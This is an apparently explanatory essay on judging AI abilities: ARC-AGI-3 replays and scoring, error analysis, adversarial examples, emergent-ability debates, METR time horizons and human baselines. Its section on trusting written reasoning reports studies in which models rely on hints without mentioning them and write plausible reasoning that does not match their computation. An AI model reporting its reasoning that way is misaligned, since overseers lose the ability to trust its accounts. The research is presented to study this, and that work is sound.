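A large language model is also very different from a network that draws one skull. As evidence that language models have similar faults, Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3 could correctly add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 is very old, and they accept that such mistakes may disappear as models grow, but argue that the disorder could remain inside the models, as it does in the network that copied the skull. That is possible, but it means that good performance can't count against their hypothesis, and only research on the insides of large models could test it.

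### Reading replays and notes

Researchers can study every move a system makes in a game of ARC-AGI-3, rather than only the final answer they get from a static puzzle. ARC Prize studied the records of GPT-6 Astra's moves. With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A system that tried everything until something worked would need far more actions.

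Astra's notes from the Standard harness recorded the positions of objects, the controls and unfinished plans. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", means that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes listed which cell to click for each control. The notes are more direct evidence of modelling and planning than the score.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In tu93, the maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote one for the combat rules, one for the patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. These programs are stronger evidence than notes because anyone can run them and see whether they predict the game correctly.

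Even when the record of a system's work contains a program, that program may not be the reason the system succeeded. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this by requiring some models to keep an executable program of each game's rules and others to keep only a description in words, though the latter could still write short programs. With GPT-5.5, the requirement to keep a program lowered the score when it came without further instructions. A version that also told the model to simplify its program and check it against all the recorded moves scored best throughout.

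But GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, completed every level of the 25 public games with only the written description, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong model can evidently play these games well without a lasting program that encodes their rules. However, the model is newer than the public games, so it may have seen material about them in training.

Replays and notes also show only part of how a system solves a task. ARC Prize selected the notes it published, and other notes may be less impressive. Astra got its best score with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves private reasoning ARC Prize can't read, so ARC Prize can't see much of how Astra achieved that score.

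### How far to trust written reasoning

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Experiments have given several reasons to doubt that it is a direct record of the model's thinking.

In one experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that suggests one of the options. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, the hint influenced that answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues mentioned such a hint less than 20% of the time when they had relied on it. In the other cases, the models' written reasoning gave an argument for the answer without mentioning the hint.

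*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a case where researchers could compare a model's written reasoning with its computation. Anthropic examined the circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model sometimes took an answer from the prompt and wrote plausible reasoning for it that didn't match the computation. Models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer (*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 2026), so the later steps can't have produced the answer, even though they look like reasoning.

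*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests checking an individual step by replacing it with its opposite and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that written steps influence the answer more when a problem needs more computation and when the model was trained specifically to reason. A written trace on a hard problem is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer than one on an easy problem, where the model may not need to write anything down.

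*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models' correct answers to school maths problems often came with invalid written reasoning, and more often when the problems were harder. This is consistent with the finding that written steps influence a model's answer, because a model can depend on its steps, get one wrong, and still reach the correct answer.

Outsiders often can't read a model's full reasoning trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI provided only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. Recent models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so even a complete trace may leave out much of it. Researchers can still change the task in all these cases, because they need only the model's answers.

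## What errors show

Researchers can also learn how a system works from its mistakes. Two pupils may work out 63 − 29 in different ways and both write 34, so the correct answer doesn't show which method each used. Wrong answers vary more, because each faulty method tends to produce its own.

### Faulty rules in subtraction

In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted to explain pupils' mistakes as well as mark them. Their computer program, BUGGY, looks for a faulty procedure, or "bug", that would produce a pupil's answers. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues credit BUGGY with bringing error analysis, previously used mainly as a teaching aid, into testing.

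One common bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Ben Zeev gives the example 63 − 29 = 46. The pupil takes 3 from 9 and writes 6, then takes 2 from 6 and writes 4. Here are the answers that this pupil and two others with different bugs would give:

| Problem | Correct answer | Takes the smaller digit from the larger | Writes 0 if the top digit is smaller | Borrows, but doesn't reduce the next digit |
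|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 − 25 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 63 − 29 | 34 | 46 | 40 | 44 |
| 85 − 38 | 47 | 53 | 50 | 57 |
| 304 − 156 | 148 | 252 | 200 | 258 |

All three pupils score 25% and get the same problems wrong. But a teacher who sees 63 − 29 = 46 can guess the pupil's rule and predict that the same pupil will write 53 and 252 for the last two problems. If the predictions are right, the teacher knows what to correct. The pupil who borrows without reducing the next digit already understands more about borrowing than the others and needs different help.

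In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) required the diagnosis of a bug to predict which problems a pupil would get wrong and which digits they would write, and to account for the whole test. Nearly all the systematic errors they found were small variations on the correct procedure. They distinguished these from slips, in which a pupil does something they didn't intend.

Their theory is that a pupil who is missing some knowledge gets stuck on a problem and improvises a way to continue. They wanted the theory to generate every bug that children have, and none of the absurd ones that experts agree no child would have. The second requirement matters because a theory that could explain any error would not predict which errors children make.

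Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs of this kind failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, describes "bug migration", in which one bug soon replaces another. A pupil's mistakes on one test may therefore be a poor guide to what the pupil will do on the next.

### Wrong answers that people share

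Adults' mistakes on abstract puzzles also follow patterns. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) recorded every change 260 people made to the answer grid while working on 75 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. In the larger of two experiments, participants solved 80% of the puzzles they attempted, with up to three tries at each.

On one puzzle, which involved completing a rotating pattern, 54 people drew the right grid at the first attempt, but 71 drew one of three wrong grids. A grid can be filled in so many ways that this many people are unlikely to have agreed by chance. The 71 people had probably misunderstood the examples in similar ways.

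In another puzzle, the solver had to turn every connected group of fewer than three same-coloured tiles green. Most people who gave one of the two common wrong answers drew it about as directly as others drew the right one. They had worked out the wrong rule but applied it competently. Across all the puzzles, people studied the examples for longer when a puzzle was hard, but they didn't waste more steps while drawing.

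The study didn't ask participants what rules they used, so people who drew the same wrong grid may have had different reasons. Ahn and colleagues also excluded anyone who solved ten puzzles or fewer, which may have made the errors look slightly more orderly. Even so, if a model scored 80% and made the same wrong choices as people, that would be better evidence of human-like reasoning than the same score with unrelated mistakes.

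### 160 games that models lost

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examines 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The scores alone show only that both models failed almost completely.

The team wrote out a winning strategy for each game. AI coding agents then compared the models' reasoning with that strategy to find where the models went wrong. The team looked for patterns across games, first for each model and then for both together, and people checked the findings. Three kinds of failure were common.

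The most common error was to identify what an action did without working out how to use it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and release paint to recreate a target picture. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another key releasing paint. It never combined the two actions to make the picture, and it scored 0% on the game.

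Models also mistook unfamiliar games for games in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as a version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. It used up its moves testing ideas that had nothing to do with the game, and again scored 0%.

The last kind of failure was winning a level without learning how the game worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using a mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite the mistake, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push things. Opus kept its theory, planned to click each target to fill it, and got no further. The record of the first level looks like a clean win, and only the model's explanation and its later failure reveal the misunderstanding.

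ARC Prize also found that the two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In the game ar25, where pieces move as mirror images of each other, Opus recognised the mirroring almost at once and cleared the first level. GPT-5.5 also noticed it but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus later discovered that the mirror's axis could move, but it then invented rules about punching holes and also failed.

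This contrast is less reliable than it looks, because the two sets of reasoning came from different set-ups. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the team ran it again in an "analysis mode" designed to make it explain how it interpreted the game and chose its moves. A model that has to keep explaining its interpretation may well mention more possibilities.

The diagnoses also differ in how much they predict. If Opus believes that clicking fills targets, it should click on targets in the next level, and it did. This comes close to the standard that Brown and VanLehn set for subtraction. "Noticed the effect but didn't understand the game" fits many lost games and doesn't predict any particular wrong move. The mistaken analogies fall in between, because a player who thinks a game is Breakout should try to hit things with a ball. It would help to know how often people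 make the same wrong guesses, since a person might also mistake ls20 for Breakout at first.

### Which diagnoses survived

When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous", but said the model was excellent at coding. OpenAI's staff were also puzzled. They read Sol's games after seeing ARC Prize's study of GPT-5.5, and at first they thought the model didn't seem very bright.

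They then traced much of the trouble to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. In one public game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. OpenAI reports that Sol completed all six levels with the corrected harness.

This result weakens the diagnosis that models can win a level without learning from it. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably have the same problem, and might also keep reopening questions they had already answered, as GPT-5.5 did. But OpenAI's experiment used only GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 would have gained. It is also unclear whether the harness treated the two companies' models alike. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's own interface already offered. If ARC Prize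 did, some of the contrast between a model that commits and one that doesn't could reflect what each was able to remember.

Forgetting is a poorer explanation for Opus 4.7's mistake in ka59, where the model kept a theory for too long. The harness carried the model's replies forward from one turn to the next. Perhaps those replies preserved the theory but not the thin evidence behind it, so the model had no reason to doubt it. Either way, Opus won the level on a false theory.

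Newer models soon did far better, and GPT-6 Astra did so even in the Standard harness, which doesn't preserve private reasoning. The earlier diagnoses may still have been right about the models they examined, but the newer models' success shows that these failures were not a fixed limit of language models, and that a diagnosis of one model may not apply to its successor.

ARC Prize had also wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. ARC Prize now describes something closer to an all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has worked out a game's mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as people do. This supports the most common diagnosis from the spring, that models detected the effects of their actions but didn't work out how the game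 worked. Astra won with notes that described how the games worked.

Gary Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI systems need symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Astra builds them but considers the key question to be how robustly it can do so. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The replays can't show whether he is right, because every game has fixed rules and a definite way to win.

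Some of the weaknesses in the spring diagnoses were visible at the time. ARC Prize's April paper printed the prompt, which tells the model that its reply will carry over to the next turn. A careful reader could have asked what happened to the reasoning that wasn't in the reply. The paper's test of a custom harness had also shown that a score of zero could depend heavily on the set-up. *ARC-AGI-3* calculates that a player pressing keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20, so a single win on an opening level is weak evidence of understanding.

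Experiments on the same models would have been more convincing than a close reading of the replays. Researchers could have rerun a lost game with the model's reasoning preserved to see whether memory was the problem. They could also have told the model the correct rules. If it still lost, it must have had trouble with planning or with reading the grid. After the win in ka59, they could have asked Opus what a click would do in a new position. It would probably have predicted teleportation, and they could have seen the mistake in the next frame, before the second level.

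### Mistakes that no child would make

People still complain about mistakes made by models with high benchmark scores. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported users' complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra the day after the model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Mistakes that seem absurd attract the most attention. For example, an image classifier might label a strawberry as a toy poodle.

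Researchers can produce such errors deliberately by changing a picture in ways people can't see. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes two well-known reactions. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a convincing fake, because they seem to work until someone gives them an unusual input. In 2018, Marcus used such errors to argue that deep learning is superficial and that people credit it with concepts it hasn't learned.

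The argument is roughly that anyone who understood what a strawberry is would never call it a poodle, so a system that does so doesn't understand. This is weak because it relies on our experience of understanding, which comes entirely from people and other animals. A person who made this mistake in good light would probably be very confused about other things too, but in a machine it may have a much narrower cause. Gemma's mistake about the random-number program, for example, came from two misleading input names, not from an inability to do the calculation.

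A blunder is still evidence against understanding, but it may count much less against a machine than against a person. Suppose a person who understands fractions makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 tries, and a person who doesn't makes it half the time. Seeing the mistake once multiplies the odds against understanding by 500. If a machine that understands fractions makes the mistake once in 20 tries, for reasons peculiar to machines, and a machine that doesn't also makes it half the time, seeing it once multiplies the odds by only ten.

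How people found the mistake also matters. If a critic tries 10,000 questions and publishes the silliest answer, readers learn that the system can fail but not how often it does. One such failure could be important to a bank that worries about fraudsters searching for weaknesses, but the other 9,999 answers matter more for estimating the system's general ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a fooled classifier is responding reasonably, but by an alien process. They cite a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the altered pictures that people can't see. The experiments show that the errors have a regular cause, but not that the response is reasonable, since the skin-cancer program that looked for rulers in photographs was consistent too. Someone who wants a classifier to recognise strawberries by what makes them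 strawberries can reasonably object if it relies on other features, even if those features are really in the picture.

They also compare these failures to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. The comparison counters the idea that one ridiculous mistake disproves understanding. But people can measure two lines with a ruler and accept that they are equal, even though one still looks longer. A fair test for a machine would therefore include seeing whether it can detect and correct its mistake when it has the means to check.

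### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a more general explanation for why people misread such errors. In their view, we tend to imagine intelligence as a ladder, with narrow AI below us and superintelligence above, so a mistake that no child would make seems to put a system below a child. They propose instead that AI is a "strange intelligence", which may be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, even within one field. This builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which combine superhuman skills with subhuman weaknesses.

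They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and say it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. They argue that any single number for general intelligence would be arbitrary, because there are very many goals and environments and no correct way to weight them. Two equally plausible formulas might give the same system very different scores. They conclude that a bizarre failure on a small range of tasks isn't evidence against general intelligence, and that an IQ score isn't evidence of broad human-like abilities.

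Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on how their abilities are weighted. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in vision, and system B scores 50 and 70. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 60. If vision counts three times as much as mathematics, B leads by 65 to 52.5. But a third system with scores of 95 and 75 beats both, however the two abilities are weighted. Some systems can therefore be compared without a single scale, and a newer model may be better than an older one at everything anyone has tested.

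The choice of weights would also matter little if different abilities nearly always rose and fell together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that they do, relying partly on psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people have several separate kinds of intelligence. Their case is weaker here, because test scores correlate positively in both people and language models. Their better argument is that those tests leave out abilities such as grasping objects, following speech, and seeing what is where in a cluttered room. Even a strong correlation among models wouldn't put models and people on the same scale. A model could be much better than a person at mathematics and much worse at vision, even when the models that are best at mathematics are also the best at vision.

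Their remaining premise is that systems built so differently from brains will fail in different places. The replays and the altered pictures support this. The premise gives us reason to expect strange errors, but not to ignore them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that such errors don't settle the matter "on their own". A failure that persists across many versions of a task, with the model's memory intact and the instructions clear, is much stronger evidence than one odd reply.

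How much a persistent failure counts against general intelligence depends on the definition. If generality is a matter of degree, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold, one such failure lowers it slightly. By ARC Prize's definition, a single human skill that a system can't learn is enough to show that it isn't an AGI, although no single success could show that it is one.

Successes are easier to interpret than failures as evidence of narrower abilities. A correct proof of an open conjecture shows that the system can do at least that much mathematics. A failure might be due to the harness, a misread grid or an ambiguous question, so tracing it to a missing ability takes more work.

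The idea of strange intelligence could also be used to excuse every error, so that none would count against a system. Brown and VanLehn avoided this problem by requiring their theory to rule out some errors as well as explain others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't offer a theory of that kind for AI, and "strange" is so far mostly a description of how the errors look to us. Someone who wants to excuse an error should be able to say what caused it, and to predict when it will happen again and when it won't.

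## Pass/fail scoring, pass marks and human baselines

Whether a system is an AGI is a yes-or-no question, but abilities usually improve by degrees, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Testers choose one for every item when they decide what counts as a right answer. They may choose another for the total score, as driving examiners do when they fail anyone who makes more than a certain number of minor mistakes. People who say a system has reached "human level" also choose one, which may be the score of an average person, an expert or the second-best of ten volunteers. Moving any of these cut-offs can turn a failure into a success even if the system hasn't changed.

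### Sudden jumps from steady progress

Suppose a calculation takes ten steps, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets the answer right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
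| 99% | 90% |

Marking only a model's final answers would show almost no progress until the model gets most steps right, and then a steep climb, even though marking each step would show improvement throughout.

Researchers argued about this effect in 2023 in a dispute over "emergent abilities". The year before, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, had used the term for abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. They listed dozens of tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. If abilities develop this way, a dangerous one could appear without warning.

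Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the sudden rises became much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model rated the correct multiple-choice option as the most likely.

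Wei answered that partial credit doesn't matter for many tasks, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks the jump remained even with gradual scoring. So the scoring rule probably explains many of the jumps but not all. Wei's point is also compatible with Schaeffer's, because the number of correct sums does rise sharply, which matters to anyone who needs the sums, but a forecaster who tracks the individual steps can predict the rise.

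Multiplying probabilities can also mislead, because real mistakes are rarely independent. On ConceptARC-100, the set of puzzles that Mondorf and colleagues generated, the best model solved 63% of the test grids. It solved all ten grids on 23% of the puzzles, compared with the roughly 1% expected if its mistakes were independent.

The same model solved none of the ten grids on 7% of the puzzles, which leaves 70% on which it solved some but not all. On those it must have averaged almost six out of ten. Its failures were concentrated on particular puzzles, so the strict score shows how many of the rules it could apply reliably, which the average doesn't. But a strict score treats a puzzle with nine correct grids like a puzzle with none, so 23% is far too low an estimate of the share of rules the model had at least partly worked out.

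The models between them solved all ten grids on about 69% of the puzzles, so faulty puzzles don't explain most of the strict failures. A shortage of examples may explain more. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch, which solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles when given three worked examples of each, and on 58% when given 24. With only three, it had probably learned rules that worked for some of the grids but not others.

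### Partial credit in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit within each game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a completed level earns

(human baseline actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. The game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1.

Take a game with five levels and a human baseline of 10 actions on each. A system completes the first four levels and fails the last:

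| Level (and weight) | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the score is 4.75 ÷ 15, or 32%. The system would score 0% if only a complete game counted, and 80% if the score were the share of levels completed. Both the squaring and the weights lower the score from 80%. It would be 43% with the weights but no squaring, and 50% with squaring but equal weights.

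*ARC-AGI-3* explains both choices. Without squaring, a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, which the designers considered too generous. They give early levels less weight because a player may get through them by luck. These are good reasons to penalise wasted actions and favour later levels, but they don't determine how large the penalty or the weights should be. A score of 32% is therefore hard to interpret without the formula, and it doesn't mean that the system is a third as good as a person.

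A system can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without matching or beating the human baseline on every level, contrary to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Suppose a system needs 8 actions on each of the first four levels and 11 on the last and hardest, where it is slower than the baseline. The fast levels score 1.15 each and the slow one scores 0.83, which gives a weighted average of 104%. A separate cap on the game's score reduces this to 100%. A perfect score does mean that the system completed every level, because the cap limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed.

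The paper's printed equation caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level to score up to 1.32, but the text and the documentation cap the level's score at 1.15.

### Tasks measured in human time

METR uses a unit that needs less explanation, which is human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt a task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed to get the task's length.
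2. An AI model attempts the task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. After many tasks, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of a task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in that time.

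Setting the required success rate at 50% makes a large difference to a model's time horizon. On METR's curve, every doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same number. Suppose that number is 2 and a model has even odds on two-hour tasks. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on half-hour tasks, so its horizon is two hours at 50% but only half an hour at 80%. At 99%, its horizon is the length of a task that a person could do in about 73 seconds.

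METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50% horizon is popular because it is easy to estimate. A 50% success rate may be enough for a programmer who can test the model's code, but far too low for someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised.

A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures, like those on ConceptARC-100, were partly concentrated on particular tasks.

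Tasks that take people longer aren't always much harder for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks taking two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model whose time horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

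The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. It also leaves out the times of people who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for the failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

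In 2026 the best models began to exceed the range that the tasks could measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer tasks in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

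The update also includes tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that the horizon for checkable software tasks doesn't extend to all research work. But "useful" is also a pass mark, and a count of zero doesn't show how close the designs came to meeting it.

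*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These horizons were estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. METR warns that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work, and that a newcomer without background knowledge is a better comparison than an experienced employee. A time horizon of a work week is therefore no reason to expect a model to do an employee's job for a week.

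### Which people set the human level

ARC Prize recruited members of the public with varied ages, jobs and education levels for its human study. It reports 458 participants, although its paper gives 486. Participants received about $130 per session plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game.

ARC Prize calls ARC-AGI-3 "100% solvable by humans" because at least two of about ten people solved each game. But in its published records of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, only 145 attempts (42%) ended in a full solution. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, while only two of 14 solved bp35 and two of 12 solved sp80.

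The 100% figure means that somebody can solve each game. Individual attempts succeeded 42% of the time, and that figure shows how an ordinary person does. The rule that two people must solve each game is also quite lenient. If only one person in five could solve a game, there would still be a 62% chance that at least two out of ten would do so. ARC Prize adds that five or more people typically solved a game, which is true of 16 of the 25.

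Counting only full solutions ignores partial progress by people as well as machines. At least nine of the 14 people who tried bp35 completed seven of its nine levels. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester counts such partial progress.

The scoring formula uses a different baseline, which ARC Prize has changed since launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players. No level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize then found a level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution, so luck could decide whether a player matched the second-best result. It replaced that baseline with the median player's action count. It also raised the limit for each level to 115%, because someone could be well ahead of the baseline on every level but one and still score below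 100% overall.

Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 10, 14, 16 and 20 actions. The change moves the baseline from 10 actions to 14, so a system that needs 20 actions earns 49% instead of 25%. ARC Prize put the overall effect of its changes at about half a percentage point. That is small on a 100-point scale, but in March the best models had scored less than half a point in total.

The new baseline is still a high standard on difficult levels, because ARC Prize takes the median only of the people who completed the level. Of the 12 people who tried the game sp80, two finished the last level, and ARC Prize uses the slower one's result as the baseline. The "median human" on that level therefore did better than ten of the people who tried the game. METR's task lengths have the same bias, since they come only from people who succeeded.

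When AI reached human level on these games depends on the standard. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with its memory intact, below the average tester's 48%. GPT-6 Astra probably passed the average tester in September, when it scored 62.7% on the semi-private games even in the Standard harness. Nobody has published an average human score for the semi-private games, so this comparison is approximate. In that harness, Astra was still 37 points short of the benchmark's own standard. Levels of AGI uses percentiles of skilled adults, so applying its standard would require results from people who are good at such games, and might give a later date.

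None of these standards suits every purpose. An employer choosing between a model and an applicant would want to know how typical applicants do. A researcher looking for something that people can do and machines can't may need only a few people who succeed. Describing one group's result as what "humans" score causes problems.

### Pass marks for AGI

A pass mark is easiest to defend when someone has to make a decision. In 2024 and 2025, ARC Prize offered a grand prize for scoring 85% in its contests, and nobody won it. The organisers needed a rule for awarding the money, even if entries scoring 84% and 86% might be equally capable. A sharp line is harder to justify for a claim that AGI has arrived, but several people have proposed one so that the claim can at least be tested.

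Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set their pass mark at eight of ten tasks in the test that the AGI Society included in its comparison. Besides an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a new video game, the tasks include writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing long programs without bugs, and translating written proofs into a form that a computer can check. The test is harder to dismiss as designed to favour one side because the two men disagree about how fast AI is advancing, and they published their criteria at the end of 2024, before anyone knew how the models of 2026 would do.

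Hardly anyone could pass, because few people can write a prize-winning screenplay and fewer still can also write a legal brief and 10,000 lines of sound code. Failing the test is no evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, unless most people lack it too. The count also treats all the tasks as equally important, so a system could pass without mastering the new video game, the task closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. And a panel of judges would have to set its own cut-off for "Oscar calibre", so deciding what counts as a good film would raise much of the same difficulty as deciding what counts as AGI.

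Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test with a single item. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. The test controls for prior knowledge, which most benchmarks can't do, because the answer wouldn't be in the training data, and physicists would recognise the answer if the system produced it.

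Existing models can't take this test, because they were all trained on text about general relativity. Someone would have to train a new one on text from before 1911, which may be too scarce to produce a model as capable as today's. They would also have to keep out later material, such as a modern editor's notes in an old book. Success would be impressive evidence of original thinking in physics, though not of broad ability. If the system failed, we'd learn very little, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed too. The pass mark is so high that we couldn't tell a poor system from one as good as a typical physics professor.

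### The charge of moving goalposts

When a system passes a test, sceptics often say the test wasn't good enough and propose a harder one. People who believe AI has arrived complain that sceptics keep moving the goalposts. ARC Prize is an obvious target for this complaint, since it has released three versions of its benchmark and is working on a fourth.

*ARC-AGI-3* answers that the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, which is "definitionally a moving target". On this view, each test covers only something that people can do and current systems can't. When systems learn to do it, the designers can test for what is left without moving the goalposts.

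ARC Prize didn't break a promise when it declined to call Astra an AGI. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. According to The Decoder, Chollet argued in March that a true AGI would eventually solve the benchmark's games because ordinary people can. That makes solving them a requirement for AGI, but a system can meet one requirement without meeting them all.

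But ARC Prize has also encouraged people to read more into the scores. Its paper describes the official leaderboard as a way to help the public sense how close AI is to human-level general intelligence. When ARC Prize published the human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If a gap on these games showed that AGI hadn't arrived, then closing the gap removes that evidence. That doesn't prove AGI has arrived, but anyone who still says it hasn't needs other evidence.

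One goalpost did move after the launch, and it moved in AI's favour, when ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median.

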